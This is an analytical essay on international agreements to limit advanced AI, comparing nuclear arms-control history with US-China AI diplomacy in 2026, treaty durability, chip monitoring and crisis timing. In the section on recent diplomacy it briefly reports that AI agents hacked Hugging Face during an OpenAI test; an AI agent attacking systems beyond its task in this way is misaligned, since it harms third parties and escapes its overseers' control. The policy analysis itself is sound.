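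Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said their statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More hopefully, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

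Talks can also last for years without restraining anyone. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but the Arms Control Association says it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much better. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No other member has left. A treaty that includes almost every country can survive the loss of one, whereas a treaty between two countries ends when either leaves. But an AI agreement might stay legally in force after a country left and still fail if that country built superintelligence.

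### Whether one failure brings down the rest

When governments establish control through separate treaties, losing one does not automatically end the others. The day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, but START I was already in force and continued until 2009. Three weeks before the withdrawal, the American and Russian presidents had also signed a separate treaty to cut deployed warheads. New START survived the end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and the two governments extended it in 2021.

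But by February 2026, none of the treaties that had limited American and Russian arsenals was left. Having separate agreements gave the two governments more time to replace the ones they lost, and they did not use it.

Suppose that five separate agreements each have an even chance of lasting ten years, and that they fail independently. The chance that all five will fail in that time is about 3 percent, and so is the chance that all five will last. On average, two or three will remain. A single settlement with the same odds has a 50 percent chance of keeping everything and a 50 percent chance of losing everything.

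Agreements between the same two governments tend to fail together, because a dispute over something else can damage all of them at once. When that happens, five treaties are not much safer than one. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States broke off their strategic stability talks. China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

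A single settlement may also be more likely to last than each smaller deal, because a government that leaves it gives up all of its benefits at once. But a dispute over one part can threaten all the others. If the United States and China disagreed about monitoring robots, for example, they might also lose their limit on training runs.

For AI, it also matters which agreements depend on one another. A cap on training compute would be nearly useless if governments had stopped telling each other where their chips were. New START's inspections and data exchanges had already stopped when the treaty expired, but because they were part of the treaty, the two governments also lost the right to resume them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has its own founding statute and would continue to exist if the Non-Proliferation Treaty collapsed. Governments could similarly put the monitoring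 of AI chips in a separate agreement, so that monitoring would continue even if they disagreed about the limits.

### Fixed terms and renegotiation

Governments can also set an end date for an agreement. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that a fixed term makes sense when nobody knows who will gain most from a deal. The parties try it for a while, see how much each one benefits, and then renegotiate how to divide the benefits. Renegotiation takes time and effort, so it is worthwhile only if they can learn enough beforehand.

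Her main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s, several industrial countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them forever, because they could not tell how the treaty would affect their security or their nuclear industries. A first term of 25 years made it easier for them to join. By 1995 they had seen how the treaty worked, and the members extended it indefinitely.

The case for a fixed term seems even stronger for AI, because neither Washington nor Beijing can know which of them would gain more from ten years of controlled progress. But Koremenos adds that governments learn little from a trial period when outside events also affect the results. If AI improved slowly under an agreement, the two governments might not know whether the agreement or a technical obstacle was the cause. If China caught up, American officials could blame the treaty even if China would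 have caught up anyway.

A fixed term also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. After 25 years, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to choose, by majority, between extending it for a further period and extending it indefinitely. New START allowed only one extension, after which the two governments needed a new treaty. This made it harder to continue New START than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If an AI agreement ended on a fixed date with no replacement, both countries might start preparing to race well before then.

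### How long an AI deal might hold

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates that the agreement in its own Plan A has roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. This second-hand figure covers both outcomes, so the chance of outright collapse must be lower.

If the yearly chance of failure *h* is constant, then (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.52, so *h* is about 6.3 percent.

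| Years after the deal begins | Chance that it is still intact |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 11 | 49% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 14% |

The scenario's deal has to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and the forecast implies an almost even chance that it will. At the forecast's failure rate, an agreement would last about 15 years on average, half as long as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That does not seem too pessimistic for a deal that requires much more than that treaty did.

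The real risk would probably vary from year to year. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and, in the scenario's later years, as reliable lie detectors made secret violations harder. But it might rise as the world built more chips and a breakout became faster, which is Forethought's worry. American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036 would also raise the risk of withdrawal. Bush left a treaty that Richard Nixon had signed, and Trump left one that Ronald Reagan had signed.

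Friedman thinks monitoring cannot make an agreement last, because inspectors can find a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He would include withdrawal periods, a way for third parties to settle disputes, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. Such laws would help most in the United States, where a new president can drop a policy much more easily than a statute.

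A deal that relies on the threat to destroy computing power could also end by mistake. In the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, its author compares Plan A with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but there is no such signal for dangerous AI, only a panel of experts who may disagree. The author suggests Chinese leaders might also hesitate to sign because an unstable American president could trigger the destruction for an unrelated reason.

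Doubts about how long a deal will last can make it end sooner. In the example based on Fearon's model, a state with a discount rate of 5 percent keeps the deal as long as cheating brings no more than 98 a year. If it also expects the deal to have a 6 percent chance of collapsing anyway each year, its effective discount rate is about 11 percent, and that limit falls to about 43. A forecast like the AI Futures Project's could therefore be partly self-fulfilling if the two governments believed it.

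### Slow progress or a halt

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Plan A with four alternatives, including Plan S, which would stop nearly all AI progress for an unspecified time. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and start another race. It argues that no treaty lasts forever and that a longer halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. It would rather superintelligence arrived sooner, under good conditions, than later in a chaotic race.

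Slow progress also gives governments and voters something to lose. In the scenario, the United States pays its citizens a $45,000 dividend from the new AI economy in 2032. A halt mainly offers safety, and if it works, people may start to think the danger was exaggerated.

This argument is reasonable, but the project's own forecast makes the difference in stability look small. A plan with a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years is not clearly more stable than one that would "plausibly" collapse in about the same time. The stronger argument for Plan A is that it needs less time. Scher and colleagues expect MIRI's halt to last until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. A halt would need a yearly risk of only about 2.4 percent to have the same chance of lasting 30 years as Plan A has of lasting eleven.

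However, Plan A's eleven years come from a scenario. If researchers had not learned to control superintelligence by 2040, the deal would have to last longer too. A collapse of Plan A would leave racers with more chips and more advanced methods than a failed halt would, but probably also with more knowledge about safety.

The AI Futures Project accepts that a halt is better if the agreement would be stable and if early gains in AI capability would do little for safety research. It also thinks the best versions of Plan S would include a planned end, with several years to prepare before development resumes. This is close to the staged route that accompanies MIRI's draft, so the two groups disagree partly about how long a halt should last.

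### Who can change the rules

A halt might last longer if its rules could change with the technology. MIRI's draft lets its council revise the limits, while Plan A leaves more to improvisation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban this, Chinese regulators think it is safe, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

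The critic objects that governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute by raw power, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures as an example. One of Plan A's authors replies that the group debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author still thinks research transparency and the threat to destroy computing power would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case.

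MIRI's council has a clearer procedure, but it needs the consent of both the United States and China. If algorithms improved and one government refused to lower the cap, the existing cap would remain and allow more capable models every year. The technical body's director could make an emergency change, but it would soon lapse without the council's approval. The draft could instead make the cap fall automatically each year unless both governments agreed to stop it, so a government that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the other.

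## Whether either kind of agreement can arrive in time

A cap has no effect until governments agree on it, and AI keeps improving while they negotiate. People who want a comprehensive agreement object that small steps will come too late. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China were still working out how to warn each other about AI accidents, a much smaller step than limiting training runs. People who prefer small steps object that negotiators could spend years on a comprehensive agreement and fail, when they could have reached several modest deals in the same time.

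The 1940s seem to support the second objection. Talks on the Baruch Plan continued until November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and the two governments had not agreed on any smaller measure either. But time spent on a grand plan is wasted only if the other side would have accepted something smaller, and if Stalin was determined to build a bomb, he would probably have refused any lesser deal that got in his way.

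The same few officials would also have to divide their time between the two approaches. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has handled AI talks with China alongside tariffs and farm purchases, and the two governments held their first AI dialogue of 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Ten steps at 90 percent

Suppose a limit on AI requires ten agreements, each 90 percent likely to succeed. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If each takes two years and can't begin until the previous one is complete, the last is completed after twenty years.

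| Number of steps | All succeed if each is 90% likely | All succeed if each is 95% likely | All succeed if each is 99% likely | Time at two years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% | 10 years |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 20 years |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% | 40 years |

A comprehensive plan saves waiting time by putting everything in one document, but it has a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Washington and Beijing would both have to sign, the US Senate would have to agree, the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would have to help, and the inspections would have to work. If five conditions like these were independent and each 80 percent likely, the plan would have a 33 percent chance of success.

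In practice, the steps tend to succeed or fail together, because they mostly depend on the same two governments. Suppose relations have an 80 percent chance of staying good, which would make each step 99 percent likely, and a 20 percent chance of turning bad, which would make each step 54 percent likely. Each step is still 90 percent likely on average, but the chance of completing all ten is 72 percent, which is higher than if the steps were independent.

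Governments can also try again after a failure. If every two-year attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, ten steps take about 22 years on average, so the governments will almost certainly finish eventually but may finish too late. They could save time by negotiating several agreements in parallel, such as those on a hotline, a register of chips and tests of monitoring devices. Two rounds of five agreements would take four years.

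On the other hand, the steps could average about 90 percent even if one of them is very hard. If nine steps are each 98 percent likely to succeed and the last is only 30 percent likely, the chance of finishing is 25 percent, and nearly all the risk is in the last step. This may be closer to the real situation, since the limit that would end the American lead is much harder to agree on than anything before it.

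The calculation also counts every unfinished sequence as a total failure. If governments take the ten steps in order and stop at the first one that fails, they complete nearly six on average. The value of those six depends on which steps they are. A hotline might prevent a war even if nothing follows it, whereas a successful test of inspection equipment is worth little if no inspections ever take place.

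### What diplomacy has produced since 2023

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, none of which set a binding limit on what anyone may build. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. In Paris in 2025, the emphasis moved towards investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. Another summit followed in New Delhi in 2026.

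The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments do not have to apply it to national security, and it does not restrict how capable AI may become.

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel warned in September 2026 that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the rest of that week at the United Nations. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security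 Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Three years of diplomacy have produced much shared language and some forums for discussion. Incremental agreements usually begin in roughly this way, but these early steps have not yet led to limits, and the country with the strongest AI companies opposes the idea.

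### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington in the same week, and afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The next exchange was due by November. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the dialogue is specifically about superintelligence. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's state news agency announced the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), but still called the technology AI.

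Other accounts described a less substantive summit. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported "no major breakthroughs", although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

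These accounts are compatible. Both governments confirmed that they had agreed to a channel, so the White House did not invent the deal, but neither explained how the channel would work. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

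It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. In early October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked when the dialogue would first meet and referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Later that month, the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the presidents' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said this meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

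The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer coordination on its risks and for keeping it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But neither that account nor Bessent's remarks the next day mentioned a session of the dialogue or any comparison of testing methods. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. If so, it was much less substantial than the one Bessent had described nine days earlier.

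Bessent did report one new result, an agreement that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says it covers "any military decisions", then only a "major military operation". The first promise is much broader, since armies make thousands of small decisions a day and already let machines make some of them, such as when to shoot down an incoming missile. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general appeal for human control but no such agreement.

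In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise extends this to major military operations. That step took two years, the same pace as in the ten-step example, and it still does not affect how companies train their models.

Meanwhile, the US and China continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The leaders parted without resolving disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

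The larger problem for an incremental approach is that it is supposed to lead to global governance, which American officials have ruled out. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, welcomed talks with China but wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI, Stan reports. Trump again opposed global rules at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

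A sequence of agreements works only if each one makes the next easier, and the present administration has promised its supporters that the hotline will not do so. It could change its mind, and the next president may have other views. The administration has rejected comprehensive plans in stronger terms, whereas two governments support the hotline.

### How much time there may be

Britain wants to start something larger. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

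- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could carry out the second and third parts soon, since disclosure and outside testing need no new science. The first part, that AI should do what people want, is closer to declaring the problem solved. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for systems much more capable than humans, and an agreement among twenty governments would not supply a method.

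Burnham also said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He had talked to the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He said that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all", and that AI could then improve itself in ways that people do not fully understand and might be unable to control.

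If Burnham is right, his own timetable looks slow. He measured progress in AI in months, but the compact needs at least a year to produce its first text. Before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The compact would follow in 2027 if the United States dropped its objections, as a set of principles that governments would then have to turn into rules.

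His assessment is a warning, not a forecast, and it gives no date. It rests partly on what AI companies told him, and they have their own reasons to describe their technology as powerful. But the AI Security Institute tests models itself, so he was not relying only on the companies' claims.

A less official but more specific scenario from the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody makes a deal. Twenty years of small steps starting now would end in 2046, and even five two-year steps taken in sequence would end in 2036.

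An agreement may also need to be reached while compliance can still be checked. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, warns in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Even terrorist groups might eventually be able to build dangerous systems. (The essay appeared in the magazine *Persuasion*, and some websites wrongly credit it to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who has a column there.)

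By a rough calculation from the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 100 in a little over four years. Intelligence agencies might not detect so few chips. If chips also doubled in speed every two years, the drop would take a little over three years.

Nobody knows how many chips superintelligence requires. If it required a million of today's chips, better algorithms alone would take more than eight years to reduce that number to 100. Even then, inspectors who arrived after twenty years would be too late. This is the strongest reason to hurry agreements on chips, even if the political ones have to wait.

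Governments can move much faster when they don't need anyone else's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could carry out cyberattacks. The Trump administration dislikes regulation, but according to Miotti, by late June, about two months later, it had ordered a system of voluntary reviews for new models and used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest ones.

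Miotti would use this speed by having the United States prohibit superintelligence at home before bringing other countries into a comprehensive agreement. Members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that stayed out. As in Kokotajlo's similar proposal, the United States would take the risk of conceding first.

### Whether to wait for a crisis

Fear can also speed up international agreements. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring prompt warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

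In both cases, much of the drafting was already done. Two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain had proposed two draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning all except underground tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985, the year before Chernobyl.

A complete AI treaty is worth writing before any government will sign it, because if a disaster suddenly made leaders willing to stop, MIRI's draft would spare their officials months of work on definitions, thresholds and inspections. They could reject half of it and still save time. A draft also costs very little compared with a diplomatic campaign, so preparing one need not prevent work on smaller deals.

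However, governments may not choose a full plan even when one is ready. When they had two nuclear test bans to choose from, they signed the more limited one. After Chernobyl they agreed to warn one another of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. Hiroshima was an even greater shock, and the Baruch Plan offered a detailed design within a year, but governments did not adopt it.

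Writing a plan in advance also doesn't mean waiting for a crisis before acting on it. ControlAI wants the whole prohibition, and its founder's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Waiting would mean relying on a disaster frightening enough to change policy in both Washington and Beijing, but mild enough to leave both governments working. It would also have to come early. Scher and colleagues think refitting existing chips with secure monitoring would take one to two years, so if the crisis came six months before superintelligence, inspectors would have to use cruder methods.

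Both governments would also have to draw the same lesson. If a Chinese model caused the damage, many Americans would conclude that the United States needed a bigger lead. The hack of Hugging Face was already a warning of sorts. Within a few months it had come up in a UN panel's report and a week of speeches, but no government had accepted a limit on AI because of it.

A crisis is also a bad time to set up basic arrangements. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his offer to remove the missiles read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963, trained operators and tested the line every day. It was ready when war broke out in the Middle East in 1967, and they used it to explain their military movements to each other.

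The American-Chinese channel may not have reached that stage. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials would need to know whom to call, how to show that nobody had ordered the attack and how quickly to expect an answer. They could settle most of this without any agreement on superintelligence. A definition of an incident would be a useful result for the Miami summit, and neither side would have to give up any technology to agree on one.

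Small institutions can help with larger agreements too. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for 29 years when Chernobyl exploded. Governments did not have to decide where to meet, whom to invite or which experts to trust, and they finished the draft convention in about four weeks that summer.

A small agreement can reduce the pressure for a larger one. Much of the public demand for a test ban came from fear of radioactive fallout, and much of the protest stopped once the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. A ban on all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not come into force.
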